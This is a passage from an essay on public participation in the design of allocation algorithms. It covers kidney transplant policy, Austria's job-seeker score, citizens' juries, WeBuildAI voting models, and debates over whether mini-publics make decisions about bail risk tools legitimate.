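The network barred the adjusted estimates in 2022 and later required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black candidates had lost. Molly McCarthy, vice chair of the network's Patient Affairs Committee and a recipient of three kidneys, told the Senate in 2023 that her committee had been raising the problem for more than a year before UNOS acted. She said UNOS treated patients "as props". McCarthy was campaigning to end UNOS's monopoly, but her complaint is serious because she was part of the consultation system.

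The donor index had its own race adjustment, which raised the estimated risk of failure for a Black donor's kidney by about 20 per cent. *Notices of approved actions* records that the board voted in June 2024 to remove the adjustment.

### The network in 2025 and 2026

The kidney committee had spent years on a successor called continuous distribution, which would replace the separate priority groups with a single score for each patient. By July 2025 the plan was "shelved for now", according to OPTN (2025), and some members were frustrated.

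The federal government has been reorganising the network, and UNOS now has a much smaller role. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that in November 2025 the network advanced a decision on lungs without involving patients and against the unanimous advice of its lung committee. OPTN (2026) reported that in March 2026 the board could not hold formal votes because it had too few patient and donor members. The legal quota for these members is therefore binding, since the board cannot vote without meeting it, but it does not guarantee that members will consult anyone else. In April the network temporarily replaced its regional meetings with national town halls, and in May it announced a public comment period on the lung formula.

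### What criminal justice lacks

Everyone in Dallas wanted the transplants to go ahead, and they disagreed only about who should come first. In Pennsylvania, the most common request was to have no tool at all. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* argues that a health service must choose among patients because it has too few organs, while a court does not have to deny defendants their freedom because of a prediction. The British jurors' votes fit this distinction, since far more of them accepted an unexplained system for matching kidneys than for criminal justice.

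The predicted event is also less disputed, because deaths are recorded far more reliably than crimes. But survival reflects unequal medical care, which is one reason people objected to maximising it.

Courts also have no equivalent of SRTR. Pennsylvania's commission asked for an outside review only after several rounds of hearings. A simulation for courts would be harder to build because it would have to predict how judges respond to a score, and Pennsylvania's judges mostly ignored the scores they were given. An agency could still publish how many people in each group would cross each proposed cut point, and how many extra days in jail would result if judges acted on the scores.

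Defendants scored by risk tools also have less power than kidney patients. Transplants depend on donors, who may stop giving if they distrust the system, so the transplant network needs public confidence in a way that a police force does not. Dialysis patients typically spend about 12 hours a week in treatment and get to know the doctors who help to write the rules, whereas defendants rarely have such contact with the people who design risk tools.

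The justice system comes closest to these conditions when it allocates something people want, such as places on Durham's Checkpoint programme. Police, victims and offenders might agree that places should be allocated to prevent as much harm as possible, and the force could publish who would get one under each proposed rule.

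## Research trials on job support, electricity and food donations

Researchers in Vienna, Brussels and Pittsburgh have run trials in which lay people discussed or designed an allocation algorithm. Nobody's job support, electricity or food depended on the result, whereas the patients and surgeons who argued over the kidney formula knew that the network would use it on real patients. The researchers chose the material and recorded how people used it, so the trials provide more evidence of what participants understood than most public hearings do.

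### Austria's job-seeker score

Between 2015 and 2021 a private company developed a system for Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) that estimated a job-seeker's chance of finding work. It used logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. The factors included gender, age group, citizenship, education, health problems, occupation, the local job market, work history and, for women only, caring duties.

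The system used two predictions to sort people into three groups. People with more than a 66 per cent chance of finding three months' work within seven months went into the high group. People with less than a 25 per cent chance of finding six months' work within two years went into the low group, and everyone else went into the middle group. An adviser would use the group to help choose between kinds of support, such as training courses or closer supervision. Advisers could overrule the system but had to give a reason.

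The AMS never used the system on real cases. The data protection authority ruled against it in August 2020. According to Eurofound (2025), an EU research agency, the Federal Administrative Court found no breach of data protection law on 1 September 2025, because advisers kept the final decision. By then the AMS had deleted the data and the project had ended, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports.

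### The Vienna trial

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together?*, presented this system to 43 people who knew little about algorithms. Thirty-one met in eight groups of three to five, and twelve took part alone. Two groups were made up of job-seekers, four of people who advise or train them, and two of members of the general public.

Participants read a mock newspaper article about the system and voted privately on whether Austria should introduce it. They then explored 36 printed sheets, each with a question and a short answer. The sheets were split evenly between the data, the model, the system's everyday use and its context, such as why the AMS wanted it. They came in three levels of detail, and participants started with the basic ones and could ask for any of the others. One sheet compared two fictional job-seekers. Martin, a cleaner with only compulsory schooling,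 had a 52 per cent chance of finding work, while Schifteh, who had a degree and was looking for work in IT, had a 30 per cent chance.

The researchers then described Harald, a 49-year-old waiter with a bad knee who had cared for his mother and wanted to retrain. Participants had to answer four questions:

- Can he change the data stored about him? (Yes.)
- Which group would the system put him in? (Low.)
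- What support would he get? (Stabilising support, not training.)
- Can he appeal? (No.)

Finally, each group had ten minutes to accept or reject the system, with conditions if it wished, and everyone voted again in private.

### Understanding alone and in groups

People working alone answered an average of 3.2 of the four questions correctly, compared with 2.2 for group members. Several individuals calculated Harald's exact chance from the weights, which no group did. Some also read as many sheets as entire groups. Schmude and colleagues think working alone made it easier to concentrate.

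Two other differences probably contributed. Individuals had 40 minutes for the reading and questions, while groups had 30 because they needed time for the joint decision. Eleven of the twelve individuals had a university education, compared with about half of the group members. Among university-educated participants, the averages were much closer, at 3.2 for individuals and about 2.9 for group members. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that discussion itself makes people understand less.

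The groups also differed greatly. In one, made up mostly of job trainers who knew and trusted each other, all five members answered every question correctly. The eight job-seekers averaged 1.6. One of them said, "I'm too stupid for that", and another compared the sheets to letters from a court, in which she understood every word but not the context. The researchers blame the dense text and the lack of trust between strangers, and suggest using simpler language and designing such material with job-seekers. If an agency consulted the public with documents like these, the advisers would probably have much more influence than the people they advise.

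Asking people whether they understand would not reveal this problem. Most participants rated their understanding the same before and after reading, even though many said they had learned a lot. One training counsellor's rating fell from 5 to 2. According to the researchers, people judge their knowledge against how much information they know exists, and the sheets showed them how much there was.

### Votes that changed

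Seven of the eight groups rejected the system. In private votes, 10 of the 31 group members supported it before the discussion and 11 afterwards. Six members had switched to yes and five to no. Two of the people working alone changed their votes, both to no.

In one group, three members switched to no after one of them, who had at first supported the system, studied the weights. He objected that it favoured men and counted caring duties only for women. "Those are strong arguments," replied another member who had supported it. Anyone in the group could check the objections against the sheets.

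Three people in a group of retirees switched to yes for weaker reasons. One thought the system would come "whether we like it or not". Another agreed "not because I've changed my mind, but because I want an overall solution". This group had concentrated on the sheets about data and paid little attention to the weights. Several members also said the system would no longer affect them.

One of the job-seekers' groups jointly voted no, but three of its five members then voted yes in private. Seven groups voted against the system and one voted for it, which makes opposition look stronger than it was, since about a third of group members still supported the system. The researchers recruited participants through civil society organisations, an employment agency and their own contacts, so neither figure is an estimate of Austrian opinion.

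### The Brussels electricity jury

*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizens' jury on how an AI system should share out electricity during a brownout, when there is not enough for everyone. The system was hypothetical, like those the Coventry and Manchester juries considered. It had no data, model or planned launch.

The organisers recruited 100 volunteers online and in the street, and an algorithm selected 20 of them to represent the region's population. The organisers paid the jurors, but only 14 came to the first of three eight-hour weekend sessions, 12 to the second and nine to the third. Those who stayed may have been more interested in AI or public affairs than those who left, and some jurors had said they volunteered because of such interests.

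A computer scientist and a legal scholar gave evidence, and jurors took home a folder of reading. Each juror wrote a story of up to 15 lines about a good or bad future with the system, to make it easier to picture. DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, provided illustrations. In another exercise, jurors had to decide which of two fictional households should get electricity first. They knew little about either household, and the discussion became emotional as they weighed need, vulnerability and solidarity.

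The jury ranked types of household and the values that mattered most, and agreed on seven principles. The system must:

- guarantee everyone's primary needs
- redistribute in favour of disadvantaged people
- cut nobody off before someone has checked their situation
- exclude data that could lead to discrimination
- collect as little data as it needs to work
- be open to audit and explained in ordinary language
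- take users' objections into account

These principles can conflict. To favour disadvantaged households, a system needs data on who is poor or ill, which is the kind of personal data that jurors wanted to limit. In a severe shortage, there may not be enough electricity for everyone's primary needs. The jury's ranking of values gives some guidance, but an engineer would still not know how much privacy to give up to find one more household that depends on medical equipment. The kidney network could show people the trade-offs of each option, but the Brussels researchers had no system to simulate.

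Pop Stefanija and Heyman acknowledge faults in the jury. They had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether to use AI at all, because the research project was about AI. One juror complained that there was "no debate about if AI is necessary". The researchers also regret inviting only academics as witnesses. People from local energy-sharing schemes could have spoken from experience, but the researchers left them out for practical reasons and because of their own assumptions about who counts as an expert. They concede that the seven principles resemble the abstract lists that experts produce without consulting anyone.

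The trial provides little evidence about whether lay people can understand an allocation tool, because there was no tool. Jurors repeatedly asked what data the system would use and how it would decide, and the researchers had no definite answers. These were sensible questions, and a jury considering a finished system could have expected answers.

### How WeBuildAI turned priorities into votes

An older project in Pittsburgh asked participants to set the weights themselves. Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a local charity, drive surplus food from shops and canteens to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Its dispatchers sometimes had to place more than 100 donations in a day. They often chose recipients for convenience, and a fifth of the recipients got 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers.

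The idea of letting models vote on people's behalf comes from *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, which its authors published in 2017. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, applied it to the charity's donations. They recruited three of its staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors, counting a couple who took part together as one volunteer. The method had five steps:

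1. The researchers chose eight factors from earlier interviews: travel time, the recipient's size, local poverty, income and access to food, the time since the last donation, the number of recent donations, and the type of food.
2. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 random pairs of recipients and chose which should get a donation. Software used these choices to estimate how much weight the person gave each factor.
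3. Participants could also write their own rule by assigning points to each factor.
4. They compared the two models, saw how each handled 50 new pairs, and chose the one that better represented their views. Of the 15 people who reached this step, ten chose the software's model and five chose their own rule.
5. For every donation, each person's model ranked all the eligible recipients. The software combined the rankings and showed a dispatcher the top twelve, and the dispatcher made the final choice.

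None of the participants had a background in programming, but they could follow graphs of their models and say where they disagreed. For the 14 people with full results, the software's models matched 83 per cent of their new choices on average, and their own rules matched 78 per cent. One volunteer's software model matched only 56 per cent, barely better than chance. A participant from a recipient organisation preferred his own rule even though it matched fewer of his choices, because he thought a policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

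The researchers combined the rankings using the Borda rule. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. All but one participant thought some groups should count for more than others. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Each of the three staff members therefore had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with three for each participant from a recipient organisation.

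Suppose a donation could go to a nearby pantry in a richer area, a pantry at a middling distance, or a distant one in the poorest area. If the members of each group agreed among themselves, the points might be:

| Group and votes | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (46) | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations (24) | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers (19) | 0 | 38 | 19 |
| Donors (11) | 0 | 11 | 22 |
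| Total | 92 | 119 | 89 |

The middle pantry wins, although only the volunteers put it first, because every other group put it second.

Lee and colleagues tested the combined models on 1,760 past donations. The half of recipients that got the least food would have received about 20 per cent of donations, up from 5 per cent under the dispatchers. The median poverty rate in the areas receiving food would have risen from 18.3 to 21.6 per cent, while the median trip would have fallen from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. These results come from a simulation, and the researchers had not yet tried the system in daily use, where a pantry might refuse a delivery or a volunteer might not turn up.

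The people who ate the food did not have their own models, because the charity lacked their contact details and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the charity worked. Staff from recipient organisations represented them instead. All but one of the participants were white, and all who gave their education had attended college.

### Adding up preferences and changing them

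The Borda rule takes people's rankings as given, but discussion may change them. In the example above, someone from the distant pantry might tell the charity's staff that its clients have no other source of fresh food. If this persuaded the staff to rank the distant pantry first, the middle one second and the nearby one last, the distant pantry would win with 181 points. Without that conversation, the staff's models would keep favouring the nearby pantry until someone rebuilt them.

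A vote also has advantages over a discussion. Each person's model counts equally, whether that person is talkative or shy, and nobody has to give in to reach agreement, as some of the retired people in Vienna did. Voting with models also works for 100 donations a day, which no committee could discuss one by one. But a vote doesn't take into account how good each person's reasons are. If one person has noticed a serious flaw in a factor and 22 have not, the 22 will usually outvote that person.

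Some participants in Pittsburgh revised their views as they built their models. One volunteer realised that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter. One staff member's own rule favoured poorer areas, but her choices between pairs favoured short trips. She kept the model based on her choices because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. How researchers ask about preferences can therefore affect the answers.

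Participants also saw the average model for each group. One staff member began to doubt that volunteers cared mostly about short drives. A volunteer lost some trust in the charity because its staff gave less weight to poverty than she did. Such differences could be a good starting point for a meeting, after which people could rebuild their models. Lee and colleagues suggest that public deliberation might be necessary where opinions are polarised.

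The project is still the main example of this approach. In his Harvard lecture *Social Choice and AI* (2026), Procaccia, one of the project's researchers, uses it to teach what he calls virtual democracy. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes similar voting for AI systems that many people build together, but does not test it.

### When nothing depends on the answer

People may behave differently when they have something to lose. The retired people in Vienna might have studied the weights if the system had scored their own children. Job-seekers might have tried harder with the difficult sheets, or stayed away from a meeting run by the agency that paid their benefits. The trial could not test this, because the AMS had already shelved the system.

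Real stakes also give people a reason to misstate their preferences. Lee and colleagues think this would rarely help them under their method, because each model votes on many donations that nobody can predict. Their argument is less convincing for factors that stay the same from one donation to the next. A pantry with 500 clients can expect to gain from almost any rule that favours large organisations, so its representative could give answers that support such a rule. Trials like these also cannot show whether an agency would accept a result it disliked, or how people would react if the algorithm they had helped to design turned them down.

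A more recent project, *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), did involve a real decision. A citizens' committee discussed which kinds of project deserved support and set some parameters of an algorithm, which then used the members' votes to select projects for funding. The algorithm builds on the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal part of a virtual budget and funds a project if its supporters can cover the cost from their parts. Each participant afterwards received a receipt showing how their share had been spent. The committee was choosing between projects, however, whereas members who scored people for job support would have to tell some of them why they had missed out.

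## Does deliberation make a decision more legitimate?

The trials in Vienna, Brussels and Pittsburgh recorded what participants thought, but a tool in use also affects people who have never heard of the jury that discussed it. Supporters who say deliberation makes a decision legitimate may mean that the decision is better, that the participants have a right to make it for everyone else, or that outsiders will accept it more readily.

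The quality of a jury's decision and its acceptance by the public are separate questions. A jury might choose a foolish cut point that the public accepts, or a sensible one that outsiders think it had no right to choose. It is hard to show that deliberation leads to better decisions about a risk tool, because people disagree about what a good cut point is. Researchers can check whether participants learn, but the evidence is mixed. Earlier studies found that members of mini-publics form better-informed judgements, while the groups in Vienna answered fewer factual questions correctly than people working alone. Public acceptance is easier to test, because researchers can ask outsiders whether they accept the result.

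### An experiment on losing

*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports an online experiment with 1,309 Irish adults. The researchers chose Ireland because most voters there have heard of citizens' assemblies. Participants first said whether they supported a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, which would replace most welfare benefits and require higher taxes. They then read a fictional account of how the country decided the matter. The researchers had the decision go against every participant, because people who get what they want tend to consider almost any procedure fair.

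The researchers randomly varied whether the final decision in the account came from parliament or a referendum. They also varied whether a mini-public had earlier agreed with the participant, disagreed, or not been held at all. The final decision always went against the participant, so it overruled a mini-public that had agreed with them and followed one that had disagreed.

Participants then rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the decision, both from 0 to 10. When parliament decided without a mini-public, the averages were about 4.8 for fairness and 5.6 for acceptance. The table shows how much each change to the process added:

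| Change to the process | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a mini-public whose advice prevails | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Adding a mini-public whose advice is overturned | +0.45 | +0.14 (may be chance) |
| Holding a referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

A mini-public made losing somewhat easier to accept, but mainly when the authorities followed its advice. Whether parliament or the voters overturned that advice made no clear difference. A referendum, in which everyone can vote, had a larger effect than either kind of mini-public.

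The gap between the first two rows could have more than one explanation. People in the first row learned that a group of informed citizens had disagreed with them, while people in the second learned that such a group had agreed with them and been overruled. Some people in the first row may have accepted defeat because they concluded they were in the minority, not because the authorities had followed the mini-public's recommendation. Germann and colleagues did check whether participants had changed their minds about the basic income, and found no difference between the versions of the story.

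Nearly all of the mini-public's effect came from people with little trust in politicians. It made no difference among those with more trust, even when parliament followed its advice. This is encouraging for supporters of citizens' juries on police and court tools, since many opponents of these tools distrust the authorities. However, distrust of politicians is not the same as distrust of the police, and comparisons between subgroups are less reliable than results for the whole sample.

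The stakes were also low. About 71 per cent of participants supported the basic income, so for most of them losing meant reading that an imaginary scheme would not go ahead. A defendant who stays in jail because of a score loses much more. Many participants had also paid little attention, and a third of those who read about a mini-public could not recall what it had recommended. But the results were similar among the roughly 40 per cent who remembered the whole story correctly.

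### When authorities ignore the advice

Authorities often do not follow a mini-public's advice in full. The French government rejected 53 per cent of the proposals from its Citizens' Convention for Climate and weakened or altered another 37 per cent. In the Irish experiment, overturning the advice removed most of the benefit, but people were no less satisfied than when there was no mini-public. In a parallel Belgian experiment on a transport question with 3,102 people, however, political support was lower when the government ignored a mini-public than when there was none.

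The two experiments measured different things in different countries, so they do not settle whether a failed consultation does lasting damage. Neither tested what happens when authorities repeatedly ignore such advice, or accept it only in part, as Amsterdam did with its Participation Council.

### Acceptance in a divided society

Acceptance may be lowest among the people who care most. Garry, Pow and colleagues studied this in Northern Ireland, where unionists want to stay in the United Kingdom and nationalists want a united Ireland (*The Perception of the Legitimacy of Citizens’ Assemblies in Deeply Divided Places?*, 2021). They asked 2,015 people whether they supported a law to protect the Irish language, an issue that divides the two sides, and then asked each person to imagine that one of six procedures had produced the decision they did not want.

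When a citizens' assembly had made the decision, 75 per cent said they would accept it. Most of the other procedures, including talks between the parties and direct rule from London, had similar rates. The exception was a referendum, at 94 per cent. The researchers set a low bar for acceptance by counting everyone who disagreed that the decision would be "impossible to accept", which could include someone who planned to campaign against it for years.

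Just over 40 per cent of strong unionists and strong nationalists would accept the assembly's decision, about half the rate among everyone else. This figure probably comes from fewer than 60 people, because only about a fifth of the sample held such strong views and they were spread over six procedures. Still, a gap of about 40 points is too large to be explained by sampling error. More than 90 per cent of strong unionists and strong nationalists would accept a referendum's result. Garry and colleagues suggest that people with strong views may object to any procedure that lets a small number of people decide for the rest.

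The researchers also interviewed 43 members of Northern Ireland's legislature. Only 17 per cent supported letting a citizens' assembly make binding decisions, and many called this undemocratic because its members would be unelected. But 61 per cent supported an assembly that made recommendations, the same share as among the public. Politicians therefore seem more willing to create mini-publics whose advice they can ignore, but these risk losing their effect on whether people accept a decision.

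Another experiment in Northern Ireland varied how members of a mini-public were selected and who was eligible. In *Mini-Publics and the Wider Public*, Pow found no evidence that these features changed the mini-public's perceived legitimacy overall, although they mattered to some individuals. An agency therefore cannot assume that the public will see a panel as more legitimate because it is described as "randomly selected".

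All of these experiments concerned ordinary policies, and their results may not carry over to algorithms. A language law or a basic income applies to everyone in much the same way, whereas a risk tool singles out individuals. People may also find it harder to judge a jury's advice on a tool they do not understand. Even if the results carry over, acceptance is not always desirable, and some critics argue that legitimacy can do harm by protecting a bad tool.

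### Lafont's case against binding mini-publics

However many people accept a jury's decision, it is a separate question whether they have good reason to. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks they do not. Some supporters of mini-publics want to give them the power to make binding decisions. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, replies that this would make a political system less democratic, even if the decisions improved. Her argument has six steps:

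1. In a democracy, people should be able to endorse the laws they live under as their own, for reasons they can accept. Otherwise others are simply coercing them.
2. A mini-public's claim to decide for everyone must rest on the quality of its deliberation or on its resemblance to the population.
3. Quality does not favour a lottery. If the aim is the best decision, a panel of experts might do better, and so might a jury that includes foreigners or leaves out people with a personal interest.
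4. Resemblance does not give each outsider a reason to defer. A sample that mirrors a divided society is itself divided, so its majority will hold values that many outsiders reject.
5. Learning weakens the resemblance. Members start with the same range of opinions as the public, but the purpose of the exercise is to change those opinions, and everyone else's stay as they were.
6. Outsiders did not choose the members and cannot vote them out.

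Lafont concludes that a binding mini-public asks outsiders to defer to it blindly. She accepts that randomly chosen citizens are less likely than politicians to have hidden agendas, but they still may not share a particular outsider's values. Someone who trusts a charity's advice on poverty cannot also trust a business lobby's opposite advice, and a mini-public contains people from both camps. An outsider could read the evidence and check which camp won, but would then be relying on their own judgement rather than the mini-public's.

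She would keep mini-publics. If a representative sample adopts a minority's view after hearing the evidence, the minority can cite that result to challenge the majority in public debate. The mini-public's conclusion gives everyone else a reason to reconsider the question, though they remain free to disagree.

### The reply to Lafont

Defenders of binding mini-publics object most to the fifth step. They argue that people learn about politics from courses, reading groups and friends without ceasing to be ordinary citizens, so a few weekends of evidence should not turn jurors into an elite. Jurors' decision-making power does set them apart, but elected representatives have such power too, and Lafont accepts that a large society needs representatives. Anyone else could have been in the jurors' place, and jurors soon return to their normal lives and have to live with what they decided.

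People can also be held to account without elections. In ancient Athens, officials chosen by lot had to justify their conduct when they left office, and the assembly could remove them earlier. A modern jury could publish its reasons, broadcast its sessions and consult the public several times before deciding. Outsiders could then examine the jury's reasons, as Lafont's first step requires.

The defenders also accuse Lafont of a double standard. In later work she defends courts that can strike down laws, although most people neither choose the judges nor hear the arguments. If a court can be democratic because citizens can bring cases and debate its rulings, they argue, then a citizens' jury that explains its decisions should count as democratic too. And if a jury can only advise, politicians make the final decision, and they may give the public no better reasons.

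### A jury that sets a cut point for bail

Suppose a county has a tool that estimates the chance that a defendant will commit a new offence if released before trial. The county asks a citizens' jury of 24 to choose the probability above which the tool will recommend detention, and promises to adopt its answer. After four days, 14 members think releasing someone who offends is three times as bad as detaining someone who would not have offended. The formula given earlier, 1/(1 + *c*), converts this ratio to a threshold of 25 per cent. The other ten think the two errors are equally bad and vote for 50 per cent.

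Suppose also that 300 defendants a year fall between the two lines, with an average probability of 35 per cent. If the tool's estimates are right, about 105 of them would offend if released and 195 would not. Under the majority's line, the tool recommends detaining all 300.

Lafont's argument is strong here. The witnesses may have corrected factual mistakes, such as the belief that most people labelled high risk will offend, but they could not tell the jurors how many harmless people it is right to detain to prevent one offence. The ten jurors who lost the vote heard the same evidence as the 14 who won, so an outsider who agrees with the ten has no reason to think that attending would have changed their mind. A defendant in the 25 to 50 per cent range has even less reason to accept the vote as their own decision.

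The claim that jurors must live with the result is weak here, because most of them will never appear before a bail judge. They share the benefit of any offences prevented, while the 195 harmless defendants bear most of the burden. Jurors considering income tax or road tolls would come much closer to deciding for themselves.

But the reply is persuasive when the alternative is a closed committee. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission tried to avoid choosing between the two kinds of error. A jury that debated this choice and published the votes on both sides would give outsiders more to argue with. Lafont could agree, since this supports publishing a jury's reasons but does not show that a vote of 14 to 10 should bind anyone.

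A shocking crime would test the arrangement further. The philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a country where mild sentences work well. Then someone who avoided prison commits a terrible crime, and politicians compete to demand harsher punishment. He would protect the policy by giving control of it to a commission that represents both experts and the people as a whole. Lafont answers that a commission would leave the public as easy to inflame as before. She thinks European politicians could not bring back the death penalty after a horrific murder, because most citizens have firmly made up their minds against it.

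If the bail jury had chosen the 50 per cent line and a released defendant then killed someone, the jury's report would do little to calm voters who had never considered the trade-off. Lafont's remedy is to persuade the whole public, which could take decades. In the meantime, the county still has to set the line somewhere, and defendants will spend time in jail because of where it is set.

### Who ends up in the room

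Mini-publics often have too many men, older people and well-educated people, although both sides of this argument usually assume for the sake of discussion that a mini-public resembles the population. Most people who are invited decline to take part. Only 3 per cent of those invited to the G1000, a large Belgian mini-public, agreed to attend, and about 30 per cent of those then selected did not turn up. For a citizens' assembly on elections in British Columbia, 7 per cent of those invited said yes.

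Organisers can correct for age or education with quotas, but they seldom set one for contact with the courts. Suppose 10 per cent of adults have a criminal record. A jury of 24 drawn at random would include two or three of them on average, and would have an 8 per cent chance of including none. If people with a record are half as likely to volunteer, perhaps because they distrust the organisers or cannot get time off work, they make up only about 5 per cent of volunteers, and the chance of a jury without any of them rises to 27 per cent.

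People with recent experience of bail and recent victims of serious crime would be even rarer. People in jail would not receive the invitation if it went to their home address. A sample designed to mirror the population includes few people from small groups, and a majority vote can then ignore them.

Organisers could reserve seats for these people, but outsiders may mind. In a later Irish experiment with 1,308 people, again about a basic income, a mini-public that matched the population raised perceived fairness by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. Over-representing people who disagreed with the respondent by 5 percentage points removed about half of this gain, and over-representing them by 20 points removed all of it. The experiment did not test seats for affected people, which the public might consider fair if organisers explained the reason. But the result suggests that a bail jury with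 six former defendants could lose some acceptance among people who want stricter bail.

Organisers could also hold separate meetings, as the RSA did with its workshops for young people from ethnic minorities. Paolo Spada and Tiago Peixoto propose combining several mini-publics to make up for failures of inclusion, according to DemocracySpot's *New publication*. This would give defendants or victims a discussion where they are not a minority of one or two. Organisers would still need a rule for what happens when the groups disagree.

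The choice between these designs depends on what kind of legitimacy the organisers want to claim. Courts dismiss potential jurors with a personal interest in a case because they want an impartial verdict. By that standard, a citizens' jury on bail should exclude recent defendants and victims. If the aim is instead to give people a say in the rules they live under, recent defendants have one of the best claims to a seat.

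### Who sets the question and picks the witnesses

The body that wants the advice also tends to control the agenda. Involve, a British participation charity, says in the Northern Ireland edition of its guide to citizens' assemblies, *Frequently asked questions*, that the government usually commissions an assembly and sets its question, while others run the process independently. The safeguards it describes include balanced evidence, skilled facilitators, an open procedure for choosing experts and the publication of all materials. These protect the discussion, but they do not widen a question that was too narrow from the start.

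Böker (2017), in *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy*, considers this a basic flaw. On this view, legitimacy requires citizens to demand reasons from the government on their own initiative. A mini-public can instead serve the authorities, who decide when citizens should deliberate and about what. Böker would prefer deliberation to be part of a country's political culture, in which people expect officials to justify themselves all the time.

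The British and Belgian juries support part of this criticism. The organisers in Coventry and Manchester fixed the trade-off between accuracy and explanation in advance, and those in Brussels discouraged debate about whether to use AI. Neither case involved a government defending a tool it had already bought, so organisers can narrow a discussion without bad motives.

The county's question to its bail jury is based on the assumptions that judges should use the tool, that its outcome variable is the right one, and that a high score should lead to detention. A juror might think that the tool should ignore minor offences, or that the county should spend the money on reminding people of their court dates. Jurors can't express either view on a ballot that lists only percentages. The county could instead ask, "How, if at all, should judges use predictions when they decide on bail?" It would get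 a less precise answer, and jurors would need more time.

Witnesses can influence the vote even if everything they say is true. A prosecutor could tell the jury that the 25 per cent line would prevent offences by 105 people a year. A public defender could say that it would jail 195 people who would have done nothing wrong. Both figures describe the same 300 defendants, but a jury that heard only the first would probably vote differently from a jury that heard only the second. If the county chooses all the witnesses, outsiders have to trust it to make sure jurors hear both figures. The county could reduce this problem by letting the prosecutor and the public defender each name some witnesses, and letting jurors call others once they know enough to see who is missing.

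## Who should have the power to say no

The county in the bail example promised to adopt its jury's cut point but did not let the jurors decide whether judges should have a tool at all. Researchers who favour more public involvement disagree about who should make that decision. Some want the competing groups to talk it through, some want elected councillors to vote on it, and others want the communities most affected to have control.

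### Deliberation, approval or control

In the dispute over COMPAS, officials may care most about accuracy and defendants about the false positive rate. Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Public(s)-in-the-Loop* to argue that there are several competing publics, so designers should not look for one "right" fairness measure or simply count votes. They suggest having the groups explain their priorities to each other and perhaps write a policy proposal together. Researchers would question participants before and after the discussion to see whether it had changed their minds.

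The groups would not have to agree, but someone would still have to choose a fairness measure, because no realistic tool can satisfy all of them when base rates differ. The paper is a short position statement that reports no trial of the idea, and it leaves open who would choose.

Green is more definite, at least about who decides whether to adopt a tool. An agency would first have to rule out uses that violate fundamental rights, however accurate the tool. It would then consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how reliable the tool is. If a decision needs a lot of judgement and the tool is unreliable, people should decide without it. If the tool is reliable, the agency could use it in such decisions only where research shows that it helps. The agency would test this with experiments, ideally with lay people first and then with the officials who would use the tool. Such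 tests might have shown in advance that Pennsylvania's judges would ignore their tool.

The agency's written case would then need approval. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses the report at an open meeting before approving or rejecting the technology. Departments can't use the technology without the council's approval, whereas Pennsylvania's tool was to take effect unless both houses of the legislature voted to stop it.

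For state and federal agencies, Green suggests a procedure called notice and comment, in which the agency publishes its proposal, invites comments and explains how the final rule responds to them. Courts can check whether the agency did this. The procedure is weaker than a council vote because the agency that wants the tool also makes the decision.

The law professor Ngozi Okidegbe would shift power to affected people. In *When They Hear Us*, a talk from February 2020, Okidegbe proposed commissions that would write the formula for any algorithm in the criminal justice system. Technical experts would sit beside people with direct experience of the system, such as former prisoners and victims of crime. Only the community members would control a "harm reduction" part of the formula, which would count reasons against detention, such as a defendant being the main carer of a child.

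When the talk appeared in print, Okidegbe noted that her position had since evolved. In *The Democratizing Potential Of Algorithms?* (2022) she calls for shifting power over bail algorithms to the racially marginalised communities most affected by them. The bail commissions she proposes would have a say in adopting and overseeing a tool as well as in designing it.

| Proposal | Who decides | Stage | Power |
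|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Left open, after competing groups deliberate | Not fixed | To explain, challenge and propose |
| Green | A city council, or an agency after public comment | Before adoption | A council can refuse; commenters are owed a response |
| Okidegbe | A commission with members from the most affected communities | Adoption, design and oversight | To make the key decisions, including whether to have a tool |

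### Okidegbe's case against consultation

Jessica Eaglin, another law professor, sets out Okidegbe's argument in *Debunking the Myth of Democratized Algorithms in Criminal Administration* (2021), a review for the online journal Jotwell. Officials and developers build bail tools largely without the communities that pretrial detention affects most. They are also introducing these tools just as those communities have found their own effective ways to fight the harms of cash bail. A community group may persuade a judge or a prosecutor, but it has much less influence over a formula others have already written. People who are detained unnecessarily then lose jobs, money and social ties, which makes it harder for them to take part in politics and change the system.

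Okidegbe considers focus groups, public hearings and appointed citizen boards inadequate because they let people comment only after officials have decided whether to have a tool. They can also do harm, since officials can cite them as proof that the system is legitimate while keeping all the power. In *To Democratize Algorithms* (2023), she calls this a "hidden cost" of public deliberation, because greater trust in an algorithm can distract people from the inequalities its use worsens.

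The Irish experiment on basic income gives this worry some support, because the mini-public mainly reassured people who distrusted politicians, the group officials would most want to calm. But it reassured them much less when its advice was overturned, so consultation may give little protection to officials who openly ignore the advice. It may better protect those who accept the minor requests and refuse the major one.

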